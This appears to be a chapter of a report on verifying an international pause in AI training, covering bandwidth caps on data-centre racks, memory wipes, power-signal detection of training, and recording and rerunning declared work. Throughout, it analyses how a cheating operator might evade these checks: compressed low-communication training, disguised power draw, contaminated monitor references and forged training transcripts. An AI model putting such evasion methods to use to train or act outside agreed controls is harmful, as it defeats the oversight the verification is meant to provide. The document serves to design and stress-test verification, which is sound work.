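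### How much data each activity moves

Scher and Thiergart worked out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group's update to the weights is about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Each group sends an update every 6.2 seconds and receives the average of all the groups' updates, so it needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

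During inference, only text has to enter or leave the group. The same 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify each token, so reading at that rate takes 85 kilobytes per second. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as this.

Someone cheating would instead use low-communication training, which sends smaller updates less often. Scher and Thiergart assumed that each of these two changes cuts the data sent a hundredfold. Together they lower the required bandwidth to 13 megabytes per second, only about 150 times what inference needs. They suggested capping the whole group of chips at 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for inference on text but about a hundredth of what low-communication training would use.

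In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text inference moved about 10 kilobytes per second. When they trained an 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still caused a burst of at least 150 megabytes per second, above their alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second.

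A careful cheat could make the DiLoCo traffic harder to notice by spreading it out and compressing it. The ordinary run must have taken nearly an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second, and the DiLoCo traffic would average 20 megabytes per second if it were spread evenly over that time. The test did not compress the updates, and the hundredfold compression that other researchers have achieved would bring that average below the threshold.

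### Removing one network and capping the other

Data centres keep their chips in racks and connect the racks with two networks. The back-end network carries updates during training and some large files during inference, mainly the intermediate results that a model stores during a long conversation. The front-end network carries prompts and answers, and occasionally loads a model onto the chips.

Plan A, a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, would remove the back-end network. Operators would probably have to rewrite some software so that a conversation's stored results stayed in the rack. But this would achieve little without a cap on front-end bandwidth. By rough estimates, a modern rack can exchange 4 terabytes per second over the back end and 1 terabyte per second over the front end, so an update for a trillion-weight model could still leave the rack in about a second.

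Estimates of how much traffic text services need vary widely. Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, starts from Google's use of about 3 million H100-equivalents to process 480 trillion tokens a month. That works out to roughly 20 kilobytes per second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, and Clymer suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for 72 newer chips running DeepSeek-R1 at full load. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from a verification startup, allows 5 to 6 megabytes per second for a similar rack, including the overhead of encryption and retries. A cap of 10 megabytes per second should therefore not affect text services, while Clymer's cap would slow a busy modern rack.

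A strict cap also makes it hard to load a model. At 125 kilobytes per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to full speed every 48 hours or so. To stop an operator from using these full-speed periods to load a newly trained model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they belong to an approved model.

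Inspectors would confirm that the back-end cables were gone and that every remaining cable into a rack went through a limiter, then rely on cameras and surprise visits to catch changes. They would not need to see anyone's code, weights or conversations. Undeclared connections are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn that a connection of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a group of chips join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and Lucid Computing suggests opening the servers to look for hidden wireless parts. The two governments could also each build a limiter and install both in series, so that neither had to trust the other's device.

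Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor was only software on the owner's machines, and they say an average developer could falsify its reports. A hardware limiter would be harder to get around, and Clymer thinks governments could install secure ones with a year's notice. A government that left the agreement could quickly undo the change by reconnecting its racks, whereas after a hardwired pause it would have to replace its chips.

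### How much a cap would slow training

The more chips are hidden, the less a cap needs to slow training on the monitored ones. The low end of the AI Futures Project's range for the hidden share is 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity. If that much were hidden and a cap slowed training on the monitored chips a thousandfold, all the monitored chips together could contribute about as much to a secret run as the hidden ones, and slowing them further would gain little. A thousandfold slowdown is therefore a reasonable target, but a demanding one. If 1.4 per cent of capacity were hidden, the same reasoning would give a target of about 70-fold.

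Suppose a cheat wants to train a model with a trillion weights on racks capped at 10 megabytes per second. At 8 bits per number, one update is 10^12 bytes, and a rack needs

10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours,

to send it. Ordinary training, which sends an update every few seconds, becomes hopeless.

The methods used for Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, do much better. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits. Including the positions of those numbers, this made an update 146 times smaller than it would have been at 32 bits per number. For a trillion weights,

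compressed update = 4 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 146 ≈ 27 gigabytes

time to send it = 27 × 10^9 ÷ 10^7 = 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

If each step takes 10 seconds, the rack computes for 5 minutes and then sends data for 45. The cap makes training take ten times as long, which is a hundredth of the target slowdown.

The 10-second step is a guess, as is the assumption that methods tested on 72 billion weights would work on a trillion. The Covenant-72B run combined updates from at most 20 participants at a time, while a frontier run would need thousands of racks, and averaging so many copies would probably make the model worse. Lidin and colleagues did not train the same model conventionally for comparison, so it is uncertain how much their compression harmed the model. All this suggests that the real slowdown would be more than tenfold. But a cheat could reduce the slowdown by exchanging updates less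 often. The table repeats the calculation for several caps and for exchanges every 500 steps.

| Cap on each rack | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown, exchanging every 30 steps | Slowdown, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes per second | 3 days | about 900-fold | about 55-fold |
| 1 megabyte per second | 7.6 hours | about 90-fold | about 6-fold |
| 10 megabytes per second | 45 minutes | 10-fold | about 1.5-fold |
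| 125 megabytes per second | under 4 minutes | under 2-fold | almost none |

The last column does not account for any loss of quality. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment on a model with 1.1 billion weights in which exchanging every 125 steps worked almost as well as ordinary training, but exchanging every 500 steps did not. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second comes close to the thousandfold target if a cheat has to exchange every 30 steps. Governments could choose this cap if they accepted that each rack would handle fewer questions.

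Caps are much less effective against smaller models. Covenant-72B's participants sent data at no more than 110 megabits (about 14 megabytes) per second, and their chips still rarely had to wait. Although they could receive data several times faster than they sent it, a 10-megabyte cap would probably have made that run take no more than a few times as long. A rack can also train a model without sending anything out, and one with 100 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's limit within eight months. A cap is therefore much more useful for a pause set near the frontier than for one set far below it.

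Lucid Computing's design is meant to prevent the training only of models larger than today's. The company assumes that a frontier model has 6 trillion weights and fits in one rack of 72 chips. Training requires storing several numbers for each weight, so training a model ten times larger would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks. A cheater would have to divide the model among them and send intermediate results for every token through the capped connections. The design would also deliver each message to a rack chosen at random, making it hard for one rack to reach another.

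Lucid estimates that a cap of 125 megabytes per second would slow training at least 350-fold, and more probably 1,000- to 10,000-fold. These figures come from an analysis by Anthropic's Claude and depend on details such as who assigns racks to routers. If the chips' owner assigned them, the slowdown could drop to 25-fold, so Lucid would have auditors assign the racks at random and keep reshuffling them. Operators would also have to move all work except inference out of the racks, including the web searches and programs that AI agents run. Lucid had not built the system when it published the design. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Lucid runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification systems and publishes its failures and successes.

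### Wiping the memory

Low-communication training also depends on memory, because each rack gradually changes its own copy of the model between exchanges. Wiping the memory would destroy those changes. The operator could then reload an approved model at full speed, but a cheat would have to reload the partly trained model through the capped connection. At 10 megabytes per second, that takes more than a day for a trillion weights, so a daily wipe would leave no time for training. Compression weakens this protection. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a model's weights could shrink to about one bit each, though this would require some retraining. The reload would then take three and a half hours.

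Since the owner's machines carry out the wipe, the owner has to prove that it happened. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a test of one method. The inspector gives the machine a random number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill all its memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A machine that had kept something else there would have to recalculate the missing data, and Amodo designed the calculation to take longer than the thousandth of a second allowed for an answer. The machine must also fill all its memory at the same time, because otherwise the owner could hide data by moving it from one disk to another.

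Amodo ran its tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to the newer GB200. It estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray, the unit that slides into a rack, would take about 43 minutes. Disks are far slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took 95 minutes to fill. Extrapolating from that single drive, Amodo estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could need over 24 hours. A whole rack would take about as long if its trays worked simultaneously. Better drives should be faster.

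Disks also contain spare space that a computer can't normally use. On one reading of Amodo Design's figures, a cheat who rewrote the drives' control software could preserve more than 100 terabytes of data per rack through a full wipe. By Lucid's figures, a trillion-weight model and everything needed to continue training it would take up only 8 to 16 terabytes. Amodo expects less than about a gigabyte to escape a wipe once it has a minimal operating system, but that estimate probably assumes that nobody has altered the drives.

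The simplest improvement is to keep the disks outside the racks, which removes the spare space and brings the time back to about 43 minutes. Amodo also plans to try writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of a system each time. Another suggestion is to connect the racks through their back-end cables to a few servers controlled by inspectors. These servers could fill the memory with random data within minutes, but inspectors would have to make sure that the fast cables led nowhere else.

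### Reinforcement learning through the cap

Bandwidth limits and memory wipes are designed to prevent training that spreads large updates across many racks. They may do little against reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference. Clymer supposes that a developer has 5 per cent of its chips in secret data centres. The other 95 per cent are monitored and produce the model's attempts at its tasks. The secret chips use the best attempts to adjust the weights, so only text has to leave the monitored racks.

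The monitored racks also need regular copies of the changing model. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte piece of a model would take over eight hours to arrive, whereas developers normally update the model every few minutes. Clymer doubts that the delay would matter much, since models already spend longer on each attempt and can learn from attempts made by an older version. An adapter would need even less bandwidth. One that was a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model would pass through a 10-megabyte-per-second cap in 17 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and adapters among the methods that might defeat a cap, and Lucid's design is not meant to stop reinforcement learning within a rack.

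Clymer thinks any one of three stronger measures would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

- accounting for more than 95 per cent of the racks' computation or memory, which would leave little room for secret attempts;
- wiping memory every few minutes, so that a new version of the model never finishes loading;
- recomputing answers accurately enough that less than 0.01 per cent of a rack's output could carry anything else.

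Clymer at first said it was unclear whether anyone could build these measures at short notice, but later added that accounting for memory and recomputing answers were probably workable. Frequent wipes look less promising because each wipe takes 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat every few minutes. The two more promising measures go well beyond limiting traffic, because inspectors would have to check what the racks had computed.

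Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around these measures, but would not count on having that long if AI systems were already speeding up research. Developers might also learn a good deal by training thousands of small models in separate racks, since only the results would have to travel over the capped connections.

### Video

The strictest caps assume that racks handle text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also generated images and short videos on their test servers. Image traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and video traffic was lower because each clip took so long to generate. But the test system had only four older chips. If image traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a rack of 72 would peak at over 12 megabytes per second, and newer chips would produce images faster. Lucid estimates that a rack reading large numbers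 of images would take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second, which helps explain why its cap is so high.

Incoming video may be a bigger problem than outgoing video. An AI agent that operates a computer by watching its screen needs a fast connection into the rack, and a model that controls robots would too. A cheat could use the same connection to load new weights. Scher and Thiergart would set separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic according to each group's declared work. Racks that handle text could then keep a strict cap while those that handle video had a looser one, but inspectors would need another way to tell whether the video racks were training.

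## Telling training from other work by its physical signals

Inspectors could also try to tell what a rack is doing by measuring the electricity it uses. Agencies that search for hidden sites look at how much power a building draws. The rise and fall of power from moment to moment is more useful for chips that inspectors already know about, because training repeats the same sequence of operations.

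### Why training leaves a pattern

Each training step starts with the same calculation as inference, called the forward pass. The chip then does the heavier backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, and finally updates the weights. The update moves a lot of data in and out of memory but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks this dip.

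In a large run, thousands of chips go through these steps together. When they pause to exchange results, the power draw of the whole cluster falls, and it rises again when the next step begins. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) model a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power about 30 per cent lower during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting electricity grids from these swings, gives a drop of 80 to 95 per cent for large clusters. Power draw during inference is less regular, because requests arrive at different times and servers keep adding new ones to the batch in progress.

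A power meter records no code, weights or data, so a government might accept one even if it would refuse to give an inspector access to its computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such sensors among six largely independent ways to check an agreement. It says inspectors could add them to existing data centres, though technical problems remain.

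Nvidia's chips already report their own power, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they disguised the training with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises that were new to it. A cheating government could also skip the disguise and send false readings, because the readings pass through software it controls. Preventing that would take tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist. Three studies in the autumn of 2026 therefore looked at measurements an inspector could make from outside the chip.

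### At the chip's power cable

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) reports measurements from a current sensor clamped around the cable powering a single H200. The sensor took 10 million readings a second. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads, covering 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting numbers.

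Their classifier used two random forests, each of which builds many decision trees from labelled examples and takes a vote among them. One forest decided whether the chip was doing AI work, and the other decided whether that work was training. Both relied on 30 measures of the current's rhythm and shape and ignored its overall level. On models it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training". Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell to about 95 per cent, so a much slower and presumably cheaper sensor might be enough.

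They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. To imitate a cheat using a new disguise, they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each in turn. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the one that was hardest to detect. Adding a test for the dip during the weight update raised that to at least 98 per cent.

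This success may have come with more false accusations against honest operators. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings and tried it on a much smaller model. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled every recording of the model reading prompts as training. Reading prompts keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, as training does, and every AI service reads prompts all day. The version that had learned only from honest work made this mistake 2.4 per cent of the time, but completely missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. Kimpson used different equipment, and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original one even on the original recordings, scoring 91 per cent. But an inspector using a classifier on unfamiliar equipment would face the same difficulty,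 and would not know in advance which kind of error to expect.

### At the building's meter

A site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 of those sensors, unless inspectors monitored only a sample of chips. A single meter where power enters the building would be far simpler, but it would measure only the building's total power. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could still reveal training (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the readings with Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own for inference. In each simulation, one large job took 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power and several small training jobs ran in the background.

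A large training run does not keep perfect time. Its rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses it. On simulated runs with a steady rhythm, such a test caught 98 per cent of five-minute recordings, but with moderate drift it caught only 23 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a drifting tone. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for the path from piece to piece that has the highest score:

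score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of pieces.

Training scores highly because one slowly changing frequency stays prominent throughout. In inference the strongest frequency keeps changing abruptly, so any path either incurs large penalties or passes through weak frequencies. With the alarm threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The method doesn't learn from examples of particular models, so it wasn't tested separately on unseen ones. Instead, the simulated runs varied in rhythm from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second.

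The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, most of the once-a-second rhythm disappears and detection falls to 32 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all, and the method caught at least 95 per cent of recordings in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but 87 per cent of the runs that used it still raised an alarm over a day of monitoring. Most of the other runs would have escaped this test however long it continued. In an experiment with a very small model, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same quality. That would be a heavy burden for a company in a race, but a government with several years of a pause ahead of it might accept it.

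The method is much worse at clearing innocent sites. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model and tested them on three classifiers that could perfectly separate ordinary training from ordinary inference. The loads included a power controller switching back and forth, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests arriving in regular bursts. Every classifier labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. An honest data centre with a switching power controller could therefore trigger false alarms constantly.

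An honest site that was allowed to train could also fail to show the pattern. Power swings on this scale can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators try to smooth them out. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 chips. Its software removed the visible training pulses and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. A sensitive detector might still find some trace of them, but nobody seems to have tested this. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that where batteries do the smoothing, inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips. That would not help at Meta's site, where the smoothing happens on the chips themselves. Inspectors could ask a site to switch such software off, but the electricity company might object.

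### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

Both of those methods test whether a signal looks like training. Scher and Thiergart suggested testing whether it looks like the work the operator has declared. Inspectors with temporary access to the code would record the chips' activity during permitted work, then check that later activity stayed close to those recordings. The inspectors would not need examples of how operators cheat, and a cheating operator would have to imitate a particular workload, not just avoid resembling training.

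Kimpson's November study tried this with a sensor on the supply cable of one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings of a model with only 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor learned what this work looks like from one set of recordings, called the fit. It then scored each new five-second recording by how unusual it was. A second set of declared recordings determined how high a score had to be to count as suspicious. Together the two sets form the reference.

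The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The typical delay before a new alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the rate for a busy chip could be much higher. Kimpson did not test disguises designed to defeat this monitor.

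A model missing from the monitor's reference would be undeclared work, and the monitor should flag it. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. These alarms are correct under the scheme's rules, but they mean that an operator must declare everything and let inspectors record it. The monitor flagged all prompt reading when Kimpson left it out of the reference. With a short reference made on one day, the monitor flagged an average of 29 per cent of the same kind of work recorded on other days, so inspectors would have to record over several sessions.

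### When training gets into the reference

The more serious problem is that the operator controls the chips when inspectors make the reference. If training is running at that time, the monitor can later fail to detect training, with no sign of a fault.

This happens because Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the recordings in the second set would count as suspicious. If they all show honest work, the threshold lies near the top of the honest scores, and training scores above it. But if slightly more than 5 per cent show training, those recordings fill the suspicious 5 per cent, and the threshold rises into the range of scores that training produces. In the experiment, it was enough to add 18 five-second recordings of training to 340 honest ones, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour. The monitor then missed every recording of the hidden training that most resembled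 declared work.

Training can also contaminate the data used to fit the monitor, which then learns to classify training as normal. When training made up 7 per cent of that data, the monitor no longer flagged any part of a separate run of ordinary full training.

In either case the contaminated monitor raises fewer alarms on honest work than an uncontaminated one, so it looks like an improvement. An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson left idle recordings out of the fit but used them to set the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. When idle recordings were left out of both steps, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong.

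If a monitor has raised no alarms, inspectors can test it by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the one contaminated by 18 recordings, which still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed the kind that was harder to distinguish from declared work. The test training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as possible. Inspectors would also have to be sure that nothing else was running while they made the reference. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors check warheads against a template and must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

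### How many alarms would be false

An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites once a day, which is within the estimated range for data centres above 10 megawatts. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites, they can expect

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms a day,

or about 3,650 a year. If one of the sites really is training in secret and the test catches it 96 per cent of the time, only about one alarm in eleven is real. With the 3 per cent false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 30 false alarms a day.

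Testing more often produces more false alarms unless inspectors combine the results. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, and judging each one separately would produce 2,880 false alarms a day across the 1,000 sites. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined a whole day's evidence before deciding, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. That would mean roughly one false alarm a day across the sites, which an inspectorate could probably handle. The 87 per cent detection rate against the most effective disguise is already based on this stricter standard.

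All these figures depend on the assumption that false alarms occur at random across sites. A faulty power controller would set off the alarm at the same site every day, and repeating the test would not help. Inspectors could study each site's equipment and learn to ignore its known rhythms, but a cheat could then use any of those rhythms to hide training.

Putting sensors on individual chips multiplies the number of false alarms. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could reasonably disregard an alarm on one chip, since a large training run would show up on many chips at once, but nobody has yet tested such a rule on a real cluster.

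### What an alarm would justify

Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. After an alarm, inspectors could ask the operator for an explanation, compare it with the site's records, and have a sample of the declared work rerun. Physical signals would be valuable even if they only helped inspectors choose which sites to visit.

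Even with better sensors, an alarm would not prove a violation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several harmless loads, including one that runs every part of a training step and then discards the new weights. It uses the same electricity as real training, so no meter can distinguish the two. A government accused of cheating could also say that the run was small enough to be permitted, so inspectors would have to know its size.

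Power readings say little about that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the fact that a meter measures only a total:

energy used = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead.

The energy used for each kind of work is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, which an operator can change. On an A100, energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on how many bits each number had, and twofold even when the number format was fixed. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster number format. That is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule that the researchers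 constructed from their measurements hid 41 per cent.

If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions considered, the ceiling on unexplained capacity fell to about 6 per cent. If that figure held for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the unexplained capacity could still reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks, though a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take more than a century.

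## Checking declared work by recording and recomputing it

Rerunning declared work can help inspectors detect secret training as well as interpret a power meter. If an operator has to record what its chips did, and inspectors may rerun any part of that record, an operator who trains in secret has many false entries to hide. Most current plans for monitoring declared chips rely on a complete record and random checks.

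### The first detailed design

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips keep the record. At random moments, the firmware would briefly stop a chip, copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash or, in practice, make a different file with the same hash. The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, its settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.

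Governments would keep a directory of who owned each chip, so that inspectors could choose chips at random. An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask for the transcript of the training run that produced it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would pick a few pairs of consecutive versions of the model, repeat the training between them and check whether the result was close to the recorded one.

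Shavit gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would have to check. It assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. With 10 million H100s in the world, they would need about 380 inspections a year to catch a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but about 760,000 to catch one of 10^24 FLOP. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 760 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Today's stock of chips is about twice as large, which would double the number of inspections and inspectors needed. The formula guarantees detection only of runs that reach twice the limit.

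The harder problem is that a cheat could try to forge an innocent transcript that ends in the same weights as the forbidden run. In the crudest version, the owner claims that the weights are just the random numbers from which training starts. Inspectors could rule that out by requiring every run to start from numbers generated in an agreed way, and owners could commit to their data before training. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training, so the owner can't commit to it in advance. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem.

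The design also needs the firmware to stay trustworthy even when the chips' owner is trying to cheat. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access to the chips could defeat the firmware's protections, and relied on inspectors to notice the physical damage from tampering.

### Six ways to check

Later work moved the monitoring off the chip. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks: that declared work happened as described, that it was allowed, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden chips. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all four.

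| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | Neither side can trust the other's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors and rerunning | Secured computers repeat declared work, and inspectors compare the total with power readings | Both sides must be able to secure the computers |
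| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The layers back each other up, but the four checks do not, so a cheat who can get around one of the checks in every layer need not defeat the other three. Baker and colleagues expect all three technical layers to remain possible to get around until substantial research and development has been done. Engineers could fit power sensors and some network taps to existing data centres.

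### From the cable to the verdict

The most complete plan for this is Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI published in June 2026. It combines taps with rerunning and would work as follows.

1. Inspectors enclose a group of chips so that data can enter and leave only through known cables. For chips that answer customers' questions, a group could be as small as a few hundred.

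2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic, divides it into pieces and calculates a hash of each piece. The tap's functions are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it from a distance.

3. The verifier receives only the hashes. A glass splitter in the cable gives the prover an identical copy of this signal. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.

4. The prover stores the full traffic, along with a manifest that describes what each stretch of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.

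5. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must then supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.

6. Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the declared model on the declared inputs, and compare the result with the recorded traffic.

7. They release a short verdict. If something is wrong, the verdict can list the hashes concerned without revealing the data.

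The order matters because the prover has to commit to its record before it learns which parts the verifier will check. Inspectors can also run new tests on the same record later, so a prover whose cheating evades today's software could still be caught by the software available in two years.

A prover that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to judge, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could have caused it. A cheating prover could blame a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a breach. The overview therefore calls for both sides to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, though it doesn't provide one.

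This scheme can detect a large secret training run without identifying it as training, because the run would send updates across the taps that the declared model could not have produced from the declared inputs. As with a bandwidth cap, a single group of chips could still train a small model without sending anything out, and 300 H100s at half speed would reach MIRI's limit in 77 days.

### Why a small sample is enough

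Suppose the verifier reruns each recorded computation with probability p. If k of the computations are false, the probability that all of them escape is

(1 − p)^k.

If a random 0.1 per cent of the declared computations are rerun, the chance that 1,000 false ones all go undetected is 37 per cent, and for 5,000 it is under 1 per cent. The reruns would take about 0.1 per cent of the site's computing power, or 1 per cent if the checking computers were ten times less efficient.

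A training run would need far more than 5,000 false entries if no single entry could cover much computation. If each entry could cover at most 10^18 FLOP, enough for Llama 3.1 405B to process about 1.2 million tokens, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need at least a million false entries. If the verifier checked only one entry in 100,000, the chance of missing every false entry would be about 0.005 per cent.

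The verifier can also choose a fixed number of checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false. That chance is the same for a site of any size, but 0.1 per cent of the records can cover more computation at a larger site. In a year at half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and 0.1 per cent of that is more than MIRI's limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP with 95 per cent confidence, the verifier would need only about 4,700 checks, chosen so that larger computations were more likely to be checked.

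These calculations apply only to recorded work. The tap cannot hash a computation's results if they never leave the group of chips.

### Accounting for the remaining time

To look for unrecorded work, inspectors can add up the chips' time. This is compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours needed for the declared work.

Rerunning the work helps with the last term. It can reveal how the operator arranged the work on the chips, such as how many requests the chips processed together. Inspectors can use this to estimate how long the work took.

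A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed, and a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP takes 1.1 billion. To enforce a strict limit of 10^24 FLOP at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would again have to explain nearly all of a year's chip-hours (99.4 per cent). They could rule out the larger run there without explaining any chip-hours, because the whole site could not finish it in a year. At a site with a million chips, they could rule out the larger run by explaining about 88 per cent.

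A chip can be busy for the whole hour and still have spare capacity. While generating answers, it may use less than a tenth of its arithmetic units, and an operator could try to use some of the rest for training. Inspectors therefore have to account for arithmetic and memory as well as time. They could make operators fill the spare capacity with pointless calculations, but that would waste electricity and might slow the service.

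The timed questions that inspectors would use to check a memory wipe could also show that a machine has no room for a second model. The overview gives a delay of about 0.1 microseconds for a machine's own working memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for memory borrowed from another server. In principle the questions could detect this difference, but Cankaya knows of nobody who has demonstrated it.

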